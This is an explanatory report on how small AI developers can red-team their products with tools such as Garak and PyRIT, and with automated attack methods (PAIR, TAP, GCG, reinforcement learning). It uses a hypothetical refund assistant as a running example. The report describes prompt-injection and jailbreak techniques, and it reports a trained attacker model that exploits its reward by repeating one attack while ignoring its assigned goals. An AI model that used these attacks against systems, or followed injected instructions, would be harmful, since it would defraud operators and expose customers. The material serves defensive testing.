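# Automated and outsourced red-teaming for AI developers without in-house safety staff

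## What does red-teaming require of a developer?

Red-teaming means deliberately attacking an AI system, with its owner's permission, to find harmful or insecure behaviour. The system under attack, called the target, may be a language model by itself or a product built around one. Large companies such as OpenAI and Microsoft hire professionals and add contractors, paid crowdworkers and unpaid volunteers (Zhang, Suh and colleagues, 2025, *Effective Automation to Support the Human Infrastructure in AI Red Teaming*). A company of ten people has no such workforce. It can download free tools such as Garak and PyRIT and pay a testing firm, but it relies on its own engineers for everything else.

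Red-teaming began in military war games, and security engineers later adapted it to computer networks. When ChatGPT appeared in November 2022, few people in AI knew the term unless they had worked in one of those two fields, according to *Red Teaming AI Red Teaming* (2025). Two papers from 2022 set the pattern for language models. In *Red Teaming Language Models with Language Models*, Perez, Huang and colleagues (2022) at DeepMind had one model write half a million questions and put them to a chatbot with 280 billion parameters (the numbers that training adjusts). A classifier, a smaller model trained to recognise offensive text, flagged 18,444 of the replies (3.7%) as failures. In *Red Teaming Language Models to Reduce Harms*, Ganguli, Lovitt and colleagues (2022) at Anthropic had 324 crowdworkers make 38,961 attempts to get an assistant to say something harmful and rate their own success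 from 0 to 4. Perez and colleagues offered their method to complement manual testing rather than replace it, partly because a flawed classifier misses failures.

Ganguli and colleagues define red-teaming as probing a model for harmful outputs and then updating the model to avoid them. The 2023 US executive order on AI, which President Trump revoked in January 2025, left out the updating and defined red-teaming as "a structured testing effort to find flaws and vulnerabilities". *OpenAI's Approach to External Red Teaming for AI Models and Systems* (2025) quotes that definition. A developer could meet the order's definition without changing its product. Under Ganguli and colleagues' definition, a developer has five tasks: write a threat model, attack the model, judge its replies, fix the failures, and test again.

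Suppose a firm of ten people, none of whom works on safety, takes an open-weight model, one whose trained parameters anyone can download, run and modify. The firm fine-tunes it (trains it further) on old support conversations and turns it into an assistant that can look up customers' orders and issue refunds. Products like this are common. In a 2025 survey by the testing company Applause, 55% said that chatbots and customer support tools were the main AI products their organisations were building, as Digitalisation World reported in *Over 70% of global organisations are developing AI applications*.

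### Jailbreaks, injections and the thing under test

A jailbreak is an input that a user writes to get a model to do what its developer trained or told it to refuse. For example, a customer might talk a shop's refund assistant into a refund that the shop's policy forbids. In a prompt injection, someone hides instructions in material the model reads, such as a web page or an email, and these make the model act against its user's wishes. For the refund assistant, the instructions might be in the free-text delivery note on an order. Usage varies, and *Can AI Judge You?* (2026), an audit of AI hiring systems, calls this "indirect" injection and also counts a user's own attempt to override the developer's prompt as "direct" injection.

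OWASP, a non-profit that publishes lists of common software risks, ranks prompt injection first on its 2025 list for applications built on language models. The danger grows with what the application can do. *Are AI-assisted Development Tools Immune to Prompt Injection?* (2026) explains that once a developer connects tools to a model, an injected instruction may trigger commands in the connected systems. The refund assistant, for example, is connected to a system that pays out money.

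Testing a model and testing an application are different jobs. A model test sends the model text and examines its reply. An application test attacks the model together with the developer's instructions, the tools, the permissions and any checks around them. An application can refund the wrong order even if its model reliably refuses to discuss weapons. Microsoft's *Lessons From Red Teaming 100 Generative AI Products* (2025) treats attacks on end-to-end systems, which go beyond model-level benchmarks, as the core of red-teaming.

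Most published safety results cover the model rather than the product built on it. *The 2025 AI Agent Index* (2026) documents 30 prominent agents, meaning AI products that take actions through tools, and lists only four with a safety report specific to the agent. The developers of 25 of the 30 disclose no internal safety results. They may have run tests without publishing the results, but a small firm looking for evidence about a product like its own will find little it can use.

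What a test can find also depends on the tester's access to the model. Black-box testers see only inputs and outputs, which is normally all that a customer of a hosted model gets. White-box testers can also inspect the model's weights (its trained parameters) and internal activity. The refund firm has the weights on its own machines, so it could in principle do white-box testing, though its staff of ten may not be able to make use of it.

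### The five tasks

Attacking and retesting are repetitive, and software or a hired firm can do most of both. The other tasks depend on facts about the product and its users that an outsider has to ask the developer for.

A threat model is a statement of who might attack or misuse a system, how, and which outcomes count as harm. The refund firm's version would include customers who want money that the shop does not owe them, strangers trying to get someone else's address, and fraudsters who plant text in an order form. It would also define how large a wrong refund has to be before it matters. A testing firm can bring a checklist of common threats, but it cannot know the shop's rules. *Can AI Judge You?* gives an example from hiring, in which someone tells the system to overlook a required qualification and put an applicant on the shortlist. That instruction is an attack if it comes from a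 rank-and-file evaluator, but a legitimate exception if it comes from an administrator whose identity the system has checked. Similarly, no tool can classify "Refund this without a return" without information about who is allowed to give that instruction.

*Red Teaming AI Red Teaming* criticises AI companies for testing what they have already built, because the original point of red-teaming was to analyse problems pre-emptively. While the refund assistant is still a sketch, the firm can easily decide that the model will only propose refunds and a person will approve them, but making that change after launch means rebuilding the product.

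Attacking is the easiest task to hand over. Software can send thousands of inputs overnight and generate many variations of a prompt that an expert wrote. But Zhang and colleagues argue that methods built for scale rely on broad, predefined strategies and lose the context of a particular system. *A Systematic Review of Algorithmic Red Teaming Methodologies* (Srivastava, Janardhan and Jauhari, 2026) illustrates this with a banking chatbot. Unless the attacks concern banking, the attack success rate (the share of attempts that the judge counts as successful) can mislead, and comparing it with another application's rate means little. So someone at the refund firm has to tell the tool or the hired tester about refunds.

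The judge is the rule or model that decides whether an attack succeeded. Some verdicts are easy to automate. For example, a few lines of code can check whether the assistant issued a refund on an order outside the return window. Others depend on policy. In an example from *Data-Prompt Co-Evolution* (Lee and Kahng, 2026), a bank's support assistant refuses a question about managing a credit score while applying for jobs, because it treats the question as an employment matter. The bank has to decide whether that refusal is a failure. In Lee and Kahng's system, a person labels the reply, writes down the reason and labels a few similar cases. A language model then uses those labels as examples to judge further replies, and the person can overrule it. That seems a sensible split for a small team, since a person labels a handful of cases instead of hundreds.

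An outside firm can recommend a fix, but the developer has to choose one and deal with its consequences. The refund firm might reword the assistant's instructions, fine-tune the model again, or cap the refund the assistant can issue without approval. Each option has a drawback, usually that it frustrates honest customers, and a tester who has never read the support queue is badly placed to judge whether the fix is worth it.

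After a fix, the firm must test again, because the fix can fail or break something else. Srivastava and colleagues recommend repeating the whole exercise in cycles, especially after a structural change to the application. Software can rerun stored attacks, but Lee and Kahng describe red-teaming as an episodic exercise whose findings rarely enter a lasting test set. A purchased test has the same weakness if the buyer files the report and later fine-tunes the model again without rerunning the attacks.

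### What each kind of developer inherits

How much of this a small developer has to do from scratch depends on where its model came from.

Most developers without in-house safety staff build on another company's model, which they reach over the internet and cannot inspect. They get the refusals that the provider trained into the model and any filters it runs on its own servers, but no protection for their own tools and data. According to *The 2025 AI Agent Index*, platforms for building agents generally offer guardrails as optional modules that the customer must set up. Developers also depend on the provider's release schedule. *Measuring Agents in Production* (Pan, Arabzadeh and colleagues, 2025) reports, from interviews with 20 teams that run agents, that a newer model can break a working product, so some teams keep the old one running alongside it. Developers therefore have reason to retest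 when the model changes, even if they have changed nothing themselves.

A firm that fine-tunes an open-weight model, like the refund firm, inherits the refusals trained into its weights and then changes those weights. Fine-tuning compromises safety "even when users do not intend to", according to the title of a paper cited in *What Counts as Attack Success?* (2026). Until the firm has tested its own version, it should treat the original developer's safety results as describing a different model. It also loses the provider's server-side filters, because no provider handles its requests. It can install its own filter, such as Llama Guard 3, a model that classifies inputs and replies as safe or unsafe, but someone has to choose the filter, run it and check what it blocks.

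A firm that trains its own model has to supply the safety training itself, and instructions in a prompt are a weak substitute. In 2022 experiments at Anthropic, Ganguli and colleagues compared a plain language model with the same model prompted with 14 sample conversations showing helpful, honest and harmless behaviour. The samples did not make it significantly harder to attack. Models given further training on human preferences did become harder to attack as they grew from 2.7 to 52 billion parameters. The hardest target at every size was a model with a filter that generated 16 replies and returned the two least harmful. That model also tended to be evasive, which is also a failure in a support assistant. These models are old, and the exact pattern may not hold today.

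The refund firm is in a minority. Of the 20 teams that Pan and colleagues interviewed, 17 used closed models and 14 did no fine-tuning or other weight training. The example is useful because the firm may have weakened its model's refusals and has also given the model access to money.

### What small developers actually test

No survey from 2025 or 2026 appears to report what small AI developers red-team or who does it for them. The closest surveys each cover only part of this.

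When Applause asked organisations about red-teaming, 33% said they use it in developing AI applications, as ITPro reported in *Red teaming comes to the fore as devs tackle AI application flaws*. The figure is for organisations in general, and Applause has a commercial interest because it sells testing. It is also unclear what the 33% were doing. *Red Teaming LLMs as Socio-Technical Practice* (2026) found through interviews that practitioners' idea of red-teaming depends on their training, so a "yes" could cover anything from a planned attack on the whole product to a few hours of entering offensive prompts.

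The survey with the most small firms is LangChain's *State of Agent Engineering*, which drew 1,340 responses in late 2025, 49% of them from companies with fewer than 100 people. Just over half of respondents (52.4%) run evaluations on a test set before release. Another 29.5% do not evaluate at all, though this falls to 22.8% among those with agents already in use. Among respondents who evaluate, 59.8% use human review and 53.3% use a language model as judge. LangChain, which sells evaluation software, does not split these results by company size or report anything on red-teaming. The survey covers tests of whether a product works, which a team can pass without trying to attack the product.

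In Gradient Flow's *2025 AI Governance Survey* of 351 respondents, only 36% of small firms (up to 500 people) had a role or office for AI governance, compared with 62% to 64% of larger firms, and 54% named pressure to ship quickly as an obstacle. The write-up gives the share of small firms that monitor their live AI systems as 9% in one place and 29% in another, so neither number is safe to use.

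The teams that Pan and colleagues interviewed put quality and correctness ahead of security. They relied on system design for security, for instance by letting an agent read data but not change it. The refund firm cannot apply that restriction, because its assistant has to change data. In the accompanying survey, 74% relied on people to check outputs, though only 31 respondents answered that question.

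Lee and Kahng interviewed only five practitioners, all in Korea or at least in Korean. Teams often kept their test cases as a list in a shared document. On one team, three developers spent an hour or two sending the system about 100 queries, then finalized the instructions if the results looked good. For abusive or brand-damaging content, where a failure would do the most harm, teams that felt they lacked the expertise sometimes hired an outside vendor.

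## How do Garak, PyRIT and similar open tools work?

A team that tests its product by typing a hundred queries can use free software to send several thousand instead. The software needs a connection to the target, a supply of attacks, a way to score the replies and a record of the results. NVIDIA's Garak comes with all four ready to run. It is a scanner, which means it sends the target attacks from a stored library and scores the replies. Microsoft's PyRIT provides components that an operator combines into a test by writing a Python program.

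The two projects have different names for similar parts:

| Job | Garak | PyRIT |
|---|---|---|
| Connect to the target | generator | target |
| Supply the attacks | probe | dataset |
| Rewrite a prompt before it goes out | buff | converter |
| Judge the reply | detector | scorer |
| Run the test | harness | orchestrator |
| Keep the record | report and hit log | memory |

### Inside Garak

Derczynski, Galinkin and colleagues (*garak*, 2024) modelled Garak on Nmap, a program that scans a computer network by sending it packets and analysing the responses. Garak sends prompts instead. An engineer starts a scan by typing one command that names the target. Garak runs all its probes unless the command names particular ones, according to NVIDIA's project page, *garak, LLM vulnerability scanner*.

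The generator connects Garak to the target, which can be any code that takes in text and returns text. Garak has ready-made generators for models on OpenAI, Hugging Face and Amazon's cloud, among others. It also has one for any product with a web API, which the engineer sets up by writing a short configuration file. The refund firm can connect Garak to the model's weights on its own machine for a model test, or to the finished assistant for an application test.

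A probe is a set of attacks aimed at one kind of weakness, and it can send thousands of prompts in a run. Some probes send well-known jailbreaks or instructions disguised in an encoding such as Base64. Others send requests for malware or prompts designed to make the model recite its training data. One tests whether the model recommends software packages that do not exist, because an attacker can publish malicious code under the missing name.

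Many of the probes send every target the same prewritten attacks, but a few adapt. In *atkgen*, a small model writes each message in response to the target's last reply. Derczynski and colleagues trained the model on conversations that Ganguli and colleagues had collected at Anthropic, using the exchanges that ended in toxic replies. They warn that developers have since used the same data to make models safer, so a newer target may already have learned from it.

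Before a prompt goes out, a buff can alter it, for example by paraphrasing it or by translating it into another language and back.

A detector scores each reply from 0 (no hit) to 1 (a hit, meaning that the attack worked). The simplest detectors search the reply for a particular string. The detector for invented packages looks up each package name in a public index of Python software. Garak uses a trained classifier for toxic or misleading text, because no fixed string would identify it. Derczynski and colleagues acknowledge that each string detector recognises one known failure and misses any new one.

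Garak's harness runs the scan. By default, it runs the probes in alphabetical order and applies the detectors each probe recommends, according to Garak's reference documentation. The user guide page *Managing it* describes an alternative harness that applies every chosen detector to every chosen probe.

NVIDIA maintains Garak with outside contributors and publishes it under the Apache 2.0 licence, so a company can use and modify it for free, including in commercial work. Version 0.17.0 came out in September 2026, according to Rubinlake's *Garak Evaluar*, a profile of the tool.

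### One probe, from prompt to report line

Suppose the refund firm wants to know whether an instruction hidden in an order's delivery note could steer its assistant. The closest match in Garak is a family of probes for latent injection, which is prompt injection buried in a longer text. According to Garak's documentation, each prompt combines an innocent request, such as to summarise a document, with the document itself. The document contains a hidden instruction that includes a trigger, a string that the model is supposed to output.

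One probe in the family uses paragraphs about the Eiffel Tower, and most of its triggers are false statements about the tower. It has three opening requests, two hidden instructions, four ways of setting the instruction apart from the surrounding text, and five triggers. Together these allow 120 combinations without changing the paragraphs.

Garak logs every attempt in a report file. Garak's *Reporting* describes a status field that starts at 0, changes to 1 when the target has replied and to 2 when a detector has scored the reply. If the assistant's summary includes the false statement, the probe's detector finds the trigger string and scores a hit, and Garak copies the attempt into a separate hit log. If the summary leaves the statement out, the assistant passes. Garak sends each prompt several times (ten by default, according to NVIDIA's page), which is useful because a model can answer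 differently each time.

When the probe finishes, Garak adds a row of totals for that probe and detector. After the whole scan, it produces a web page summarising the results. The AI Vulnerability Database (AVID), a public archive, holds a result for this same Eiffel Tower probe on Kimi K2, an open-weight model from Moonshot AI. The model passed 215 of 256 attempts, for a score of 84.0, and the entry has a green mark beside the score (AVID, 2026). The other 41 replies contained a trigger, so the attack success rate was 16%.

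A rate of 16% might be acceptable for a program that summarises travel guides, but an assistant that pays out money should do much better. Garak also grades a target by comparing its pass rate with the average and spread of a group of state-of-the-art models, according to Garak's *Calibration*. A good grade therefore means that the target does well relative to those models, which may also fail often.

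This row of totals also measures something slightly different from what the refund firm wanted to know. Garak put the hidden instruction in a chat message about the Eiffel Tower, whereas a real attacker would put it in a delivery note, which the assistant reads when it looks up an order. The firm could write its own latent-injection probe by filling in five lists: the requests, the documents, the hidden instructions, the triggers, and the wording that carries each trigger. Using order records as the documents would bring the test closer to the real attack. But the detector would still check only the assistant's reply, so if the assistant issued a refund without mentioning it, Garak would count the attempt as a pass.

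### The parts of PyRIT

Microsoft's red team began writing PyRIT, the Python Risk Identification Tool, in 2022 as a set of one-off scripts. The team had used it in more than 100 operations by the time the paper *PyRIT* (Lopez Munoz, Minnich and colleagues, 2024) described its design. The tool has six components, and users can choose only the ones a test needs. The delivery-note attack shows what each component does.

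In PyRIT, a target is anything the tool can send data to. This is usually a model or an application, but a target can also email a jailbreak or add one to a website that a model may later read. The refund firm could write one target that puts a hidden instruction in the delivery note of a test order, and another that asks the assistant about that order. The instruction would reach the assistant by the route a fraudster would use, which is more realistic than pasting it into the chat.

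PyRIT's datasets hold the prompts. Some prompts are complete, and others are templates into which PyRIT inserts a request. According to PyRIT's *Releases*, the software has separated prompts from objectives, which state what an attack should achieve, since version 0.10.0. For the refund firm, an objective might be to get a refund on an order that is past its return date.

Converters rewrite a prompt before PyRIT sends it. Simple ones swap letters for similar-looking symbols or apply a cipher. Others have a language model translate the prompt, rephrase it or change its tone, and some turn text into an image or speech. A user can chain several converters. A translation converter is an obvious choice if the refund assistant serves customers in several countries, since a model may refuse a request in English but accept it in another language.

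A scorer can be a rule, a trained classifier or a language model that receives the reply and a question about it. It returns true or false, a position on a scale, or a category. The refund firm would do best with a rule that checks the test order in its own database, because that would catch a refund even if the assistant never mentioned it. PyRIT does not come with such a rule, so an engineer has to write it.

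Memory stores every exchange in a database. It saves each prompt both before and after the converters change it, so anyone reading the log can see the original text of an enciphered prompt.

The orchestrator combines the other parts into an attack. A simple orchestrator converts a list of prompts and sends them one by one. A multi-turn orchestrator brings in a second language model as the attacker and works in a loop:

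1. The operator gives the attacking model an objective in plain words.
2. The attacking model writes a message, the converters alter it, and PyRIT sends it to the target.
3. A scorer checks whether the target's reply meets the objective.
4. If it does not, the attacking model writes another message in light of the reply, and the loop repeats until the attack succeeds or reaches a limit on turns.

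This makes the attack adaptive. PyRIT includes several published algorithms that differ in how they choose the next message.

Lopez Munoz and colleagues demonstrated the loop on Gandalf, a game by the security company Lakera in which players try to trick a chatbot into revealing a password. Its ten levels have progressively stronger defences. With GPT-4o as the attacking model, PyRIT extracted the passwords for levels 1 to 4. This shows that the loop works, but on an easy problem, and the team had to write a custom target and scorers for the game.

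Microsoft has since rewritten large parts of the package. Version 0.10.0 restructured the attacks and prepared for a command-line scanner, so the word "orchestrator" now appears mainly in older descriptions. Rubinlake's *PyRIT Assess* dates version 1.0.0 to 24 July 2026, and Microsoft's download page, *Python Risk Identification Tool for generative AI (PyRIT)*, lists 1.1.0 as the current release. PyRIT's MIT licence is about as permissive as Garak's.

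Garak, a scanner, and PyRIT, a toolkit, have become more alike. Garak now has probes that adapt, and PyRIT 1.0.0 adopted some of Garak's techniques. But new users still start differently. A Garak user names a target and gets a report, because someone else has already matched attacks to detectors. A PyRIT user defines success, chooses the attack and scorer, and writes code for any target PyRIT doesn't already support. That extra work lets PyRIT test specific rules, such as one shop's refund policy, more closely than Garak's stored attacks can.

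When Microsoft released PyRIT in February 2024, it said the tool "is not a replacement for manual red teaming of generative AI systems." In one exercise on a Copilot product, its team used PyRIT to generate several thousand malicious prompts and score the replies in hours instead of weeks. The company describes the results as hot spots, which a security professional then explores by hand. At Microsoft, a member of the AI red team does this work. The refund firm has nobody in that role to investigate the hot spots.

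### How well PyRIT tests an agent

The refund assistant is an agent because it acts on orders through tools. *Evaluating PyRIT for Agentic AI Red Teaming* examined how well PyRIT suits such systems. The Cloud Security Alliance, an industry body, produced the evaluation with the OWASP AI Exchange and published it in June 2026.

The evaluators connected PyRIT to GPT-4 and to Microsoft's Azure OpenAI service, then scripted attacks from their earlier guide to red-teaming agents. To test role escalation, they told the model that it had gained administrator powers and asked it to use them. To test memory poisoning, they referred to permissions that nobody had granted, and to test tool misuse, they asked for forbidden actions in connected systems. Scorers then checked whether the model had refused.

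The evaluators rated PyRIT ready for production use in the tasks Microsoft built it for: sending large batches of prompts, holding multi-turn conversations, converting prompts, scoring replies and logging everything. They also found it easy to run from a script, so a team could repeat its tests automatically after each product change.

The gaps concern everything an agent does besides writing text. PyRIT can record how a model responds when someone asks it to misuse a tool, but it cannot by itself observe whether the agent called the tool. It does not track an agent's internal state and cannot test several agents working together. It can hold a long conversation but has no built-in way to detect drift in an agent's behaviour. For the refund firm, the most serious gap is that PyRIT cannot see tool calls. Unless the firm connects PyRIT to the order database, it could log a reply that promises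 a refund but not whether money had moved.

The targets listed in the evaluation are model services, and the Alliance notes that the roles, memories and permissions in such tests are simulated. The results are therefore little evidence of how PyRIT performs on a working agent with real permissions. The Alliance also gives scores of over 95% for core red-teaming, 80% for testing an agent's replies, 40% for checking the agent as a whole system and 30% for built-in reporting. These scores are best read as the evaluators' opinions, because the Alliance does not explain how it calculated them and the 95% also covers reporting, which has its own score of 30%.

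The results in an appendix (one success in 20 prompts for memory poisoning and none in 20 for tool misuse) are probably sample values, because they appear under a heading about the expected output format and the plan's next step is to run the tests. The evaluation also came out a few weeks before version 1.0.0, which may have narrowed some of the gaps.

### What Microsoft's hosted agent and Promptfoo add

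The Alliance complains that many established models refuse to write attacks, so a PyRIT user has to find one that will and then check that its attacks are any good. Microsoft's *Introducing AI Red Teaming Agent* (2025) announced a way round this, a hosted service built on PyRIT within the Azure AI Foundry platform. The customer provides the address of a model or application. Microsoft supplies an attacking model it has fine-tuned for the job, attack strategies labelled easy, moderate and difficult, the judges, and a scorecard that breaks down the attack success rate by risk type and attack difficulty. It bills the customer for the judging.

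This spares a small team most of the set-up, and the scorecard is easier to show to a manager or customer than a database of conversations. But Microsoft's April 2025 public preview tested for unsafe content using single-turn attacks. A refund outside the return window is not unsafe content in that sense, so the refund firm could get a clean scorecard and still lose money. Microsoft says the most effective strategies it has seen use automated tools to find possible risks and human experts to analyse them.

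Promptfoo, another open-source tool, mainly saves work after the first scan. Unlike PyRIT, it has dashboards that show which tests pass and fail as a product changes, according to AI Era's *PyRIT*, a page in a personal wiki. Those dashboards would help with the problem Lee and Kahng described, that red-teaming findings rarely enter a lasting test set. Scanning with Promptfoo is free. According to Sacra's *Garak Pressures Promptfoo's Free Tier*, an analyst's note, the paid product has to justify its price through team workflows, dashboards, managed operation and continuous monitoring. A team with one engineer and a few dozen tests may not need any of those.

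### What the user has to know

Garak is the easiest of these tools for a beginner, because anyone who can use a command line and has access to a model can run a scan. Choosing the probes takes more thought. The refund firm should include those for prompt injection and jailbreaks. It should also include the one for leaks of private data, because its assistant handles customers' addresses. It can probably skip the one for invented software packages. Running every probe takes longer, costs more money, and produces failures that do not matter to a shop.

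Next, someone has to describe the application's own rules. Derczynski and colleagues hold that a model cannot fail without a policy, because nothing defines what it should have done. Garak's developers are working on a feature that accounts for what a particular product should and should not do. It also checks how the model behaves without an attack, because an attack makes no difference if the model would have given the same answer anyway. Garak's *Context-Aware Scanning (CAS)* describes the feature as experimental and incomplete as of July 2026.

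Until that feature works, the firm needs an engineer who knows Python to write its rules into custom probes and detectors. NVIDIA's instructions advise starting from one of Garak's existing templates and changing as little as possible. The firm will probably have to maintain the result itself. According to Garak's *Writing a Probe*, the maintainers accept new probes only if they are novel, come with evidence that they work and generate a reasonable number of prompts, so a probe for one shop's return policy would be unlikely to qualify.

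Interpreting Garak's output is harder than running the scan. A report can group the same results by OWASP's list of risks or by another scheme, and Derczynski and colleagues show that the headline scores change with the grouping. A model may also fail more tests because it is more capable. In an example on NVIDIA's page, ChatGPT failed the tests of encoded instructions much more often than an older and weaker model did, probably because the older model could not decode most of the instructions and so could not follow them. A firm that upgrades its model and sees more failures should therefore read some of the replies in the hit log before concluding that the new model's safety training is worse. Derczynski and colleagues designed Garak to support human assessment and consider it pointless to treat its results as a benchmark.

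PyRIT requires all of this, and its user must also choose the attacking model, the converters and the scorer, and write the scorer's instructions. The Cloud Security Alliance found PyRIT hard for beginners to learn and noted that it has no official curated library of attack patterns, although it does come with some known jailbreaks. The refund firm could sensibly start with a Garak scan using a handful of relevant probes, then run one PyRIT test of the delivery-note attack. The PyRIT test needs an engineer who can write the two targets and the database check, and someone who knows the refund policy well enough to say which refunds were wrong.

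## How does software generate new attacks?

A scanner's static attacks are stored prompts that it sends unchanged to every target. A developer can train its model to refuse them and still have a product that fails against a new attack. Software writes new attacks by trial and error. In PyRIT's multi-turn loop, for example, one model rewrites a message until a scorer reports success.

Nasr, Carlini and colleagues (2025), in *The Attacker Moves Second*, describe four steps common to most adaptive attacks, a term that also covers attacks designed against a target's particular defences. The software proposes prompts, scores the replies, selects the best candidates and updates its strategy:

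```
pool = starting prompts
successes = empty list
repeat until the query budget runs out:
    candidates = propose(pool, strategy)
    for each candidate:
        reply = target(candidate)
        score[candidate] = judge(candidate, reply)
        if the attack worked, add candidate to successes
    pool = select(pool + candidates, score)
    strategy = update(strategy, pool, score)
```

Suppose the refund firm wants to find delivery notes that make its assistant issue a wrong refund. A language model proposes eight notes. The software puts each one in a test order, asks the assistant about that order and scores the result. It keeps the two notes that came closest to causing a wrong refund, shows them to the language model with their scores, and asks for eight more.

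Software can rank failed attacks by how close they came only if the score has degrees. A check of the order database returns yes or no, so every failed note gets the same score. Nasr and colleagues point out that a pass/fail score gives the search no way to measure progress, which makes it little better than random guessing. In their own search, they also gave the attacking model the target's written output. The refund firm could use the database to check whether an attack succeeded and guide the search with a second score that rises as the assistant goes from ignoring the note to mentioning a refund to proposing one.

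### Models that revise their own prompts

The simplest version of the loop is PAIR (Prompt Automatic Iterative Refinement), which Chao, Robey and colleagues introduced in *Jailbreaking Black Box Large Language Models in Twenty Queries* (2023). It works much like PyRIT's loop, except that the target receives each prompt in a fresh conversation. Only the attacking model keeps the history of prompts, replies and the judge's marks. A pass/fail mark is enough for PAIR because the attacking model also receives the target's reply, and a partial answer can suggest what to try next.

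PAIR has almost no selection step, since each conversation continues from its last attempt. By default it runs 30 conversations of at most three attempts each, because Chao and colleagues found that many short conversations worked better than a few long ones. Attacking Vicuna, an open-weight model, took 34 seconds and cost less than three cents on average. In a test on 100 harmful requests, PAIR succeeded on 88% with Vicuna, 48% with GPT-4, 4% with Llama 2 and none with Claude 2. These models are all several generations old, but the range is still a useful warning that the same attack can look effective or useless depending on the target.

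Mehrotra, Zampetakis and colleagues (2023), in *Tree of Attacks*, added selection. Their method, TAP, repeats four steps:

1. The attacking model writes several variations of each prompt it has kept.
2. A second model, the evaluator, discards variations that look unlikely to work.
3. The target answers the rest, and the evaluator scores its replies.
4. If nothing has succeeded, TAP keeps the highest-scoring prompts and branches again from those.

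Against GPT-4, TAP succeeded on 90% of requests with an average of 28.8 queries, while the best earlier method succeeded on 60% with an average of 37.7. Mehrotra and colleagues also tested TAP with parts removed. When the attacking model wrote only one variation at a time, success against GPT-4 Turbo fell from 84% to 48%. Without pruning, the success rate stayed within 12 percentage points of the full version's, but TAP sent nearly twice as many queries to the target.

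Those counts leave out calls to the attacking model and the evaluator, which a small firm also pays for. *AutoRedTeamer* (Zhou, Wu and colleagues, 2025) counts calls to every model and reports about 26 per test case for PAIR and between 632 and 762 for TAP. Both methods had a 60% success rate against Llama 3.1 70B, but against GPT-4o TAP succeeded 66% of the time and PAIR 53%. PAIR looks like the better first choice for a firm that hosts its own target and pays for the attacking model. TAP makes more sense if calls to the target are the main expense or are rate-limited.

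### Gradient methods

A tester with the target's weights can calculate which changes to a prompt would help instead of guessing. Greedy Coordinate Gradient (GCG), from Zou, Wang and colleagues (2023), in *Universal and Transferable Adversarial Attacks on Aligned Language Models*, adds a short string of tokens (words or word fragments) to a harmful request. It then adjusts the string to minimise this quantity, called the loss:

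```
loss = −log P(the reply opens by agreeing | request + added string)
```

Zou and colleagues target only the opening of the reply because a model that starts by agreeing tends to continue. At each step, GCG uses the gradient to estimate how each possible token substitution would change the loss, and lists promising tokens for every position in the string. It then computes the actual loss for a random sample of these single-token swaps and keeps the best. In the comparison by Chao and colleagues, GCG ran for 500 steps with 512 candidates at each, or about 256,000 evaluations per request. It succeeded on 56% of requests with Vicuna, while PAIR succeeded on 88%, with about ten queries per success.

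Customers of a hosted model cannot compute these gradients, but strings that work on one model sometimes work on another. Zou and colleagues optimised strings on open-weight models and succeeded up to 84% of the time against GPT-3.5 and GPT-4, and 2.1% of the time against Claude. Chao and colleagues later tested GCG strings from Vicuna on a newer GPT-4, where they worked only 4% of the time. The strings usually look like gibberish, so a filter for improbable text can catch them. In 2025, Nasr and colleagues still considered gradient attacks on language models unreliable and generally recommended methods that work on ordinary text.

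The refund firm has the model's weights, so it could run GCG, but it would learn more from readable attacks. A fraudster is more likely to write a plausible delivery note than to optimise a meaningless string.

### Reinforcement learning and the repeated attack

Unlike PAIR and TAP, reinforcement learning changes the attacking model's weights. The attacking model writes prompts, the judge's score serves as a reward, and training makes high-scoring prompts more likely. In the version by Nasr and colleagues, the attacking model runs 32 sessions for each test case, with five rounds in each session to improve the attack, and the training algorithm then adjusts the model's weights. The tester needs an attacking model that it can train and that does not refuse to write attacks, which in practice means an open-weight model or a laboratory's own.

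If a model is rewarded only for successful attacks, repeating a working attack earns as much as finding it did, while an untried idea will probably earn nothing. Training therefore makes the working attack more frequent, which gives it more chances to earn reward and crowds out everything else. Beutel, Xiao and colleagues (2024) measured this at OpenAI, with GPT-4 Turbo as the target, in *Diverse and Effective Red Teaming with Auto-generated Rewards and Multi-step Reinforcement Learning*. Plain reinforcement learning succeeded 96% of the time, but its diversity score was 0.02, on a scale where identical attacks would score 0. An untrained model prompted with a single example scored 0.24 for diversity and succeeded 1% of the time.

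The trained attacker had also stopped following instructions. Beutel and colleagues gave it a specific goal for each attack, and its success rate at those goals was zero. It had found one way to make the target produce something that a moderation filter would flag, and it used that method whatever the goal was, so even thousands of flagged outputs would have shown a developer only one weakness.

*Curiosity-driven Red-teaming for Large Language Models*, a 2024 paper, adds two terms to the reward. One favours unpredictable output, and the other favours prompts unlike earlier ones, so an attack receives less reward each time it recurs. *DiveR-CT* (2024) reports that novelty rewards based on past attacks encourage variety at first but lose their effect as training goes on. When Beutel and colleagues tried the curiosity reward, diversity rose to 0.08, but the attacks still looked much alike to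 a human reader.

Beutel and colleagues had the attacker write a sequence of attacks on the same goal and multiplied four scores:

```
reward  = success × closeness to a sample attack × novelty × brevity
novelty = 1 − similarity to the most similar earlier attack
```

Because the scores multiply, an attack that does badly on one earns little overall. The closeness term applies only to the first attack in a sequence, and the novelty term only to later ones. Brevity matters because an attacker could otherwise make an old attack look new by padding it with random text. This version succeeded 86% of the time, with a diversity score of 0.15. But it met the specific goal in only 3% of cases, so the moderation filter still dominated the reward.

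The method did better on prompt injection, succeeding on 42% of attempts, compared with 2% for the untrained attacker. In this setting, a language model answered a yes/no question written for each goal, with no competing general filter. This result is more relevant to the refund firm, whose main worry is a particular action rather than offensive text.

Novelty does not guarantee coverage. A search could find a thousand original ways to obtain a wrong refund and never test whether the assistant reveals a customer's address. Wei, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *Learning-Based Automated Adversarial Red-Teaming for Robustness Evaluation of Large Language Models*, write the whole task as an optimisation problem. For a set of attacks *A* and *m* categories of harm:

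```
maximise    the sum, over every attack a in A and category j, of  w_j × V_j(a)

subject to  size of A       ≤ N    (the budget)
            diversity of A  ≥ δ
            coverage of A   ≥ γ

coverage = (categories in which some attack in A scores above a threshold) / m
```

*V_j(a)* is the judge's score, from 0 to 1, for how badly the target failed in category *j*, and *w_j* is the weight the tester gives that category. If the refund firm lists wrong refunds, leaked addresses, altered orders and abusive replies, fifty attacks that all produce wrong refunds have a coverage of 25%. Only failures count towards coverage, so if the assistant never leaks an address, coverage stays below 100% however thoroughly the firm tests it. The firm should therefore also record how many attempts it made in each category.

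Wei and colleagues report that their method found 47 confirmed vulnerabilities across six categories in GPT-OSS-20B, an open-weight model from OpenAI. AdvPrompter, another automated method, found 23 with the same budget. Wei and colleagues attribute the gain partly to the diversity requirement, which kept the search from settling on a few templates, and the coverage requirement, which kept it from neglecting whole categories.

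### Filling a grid

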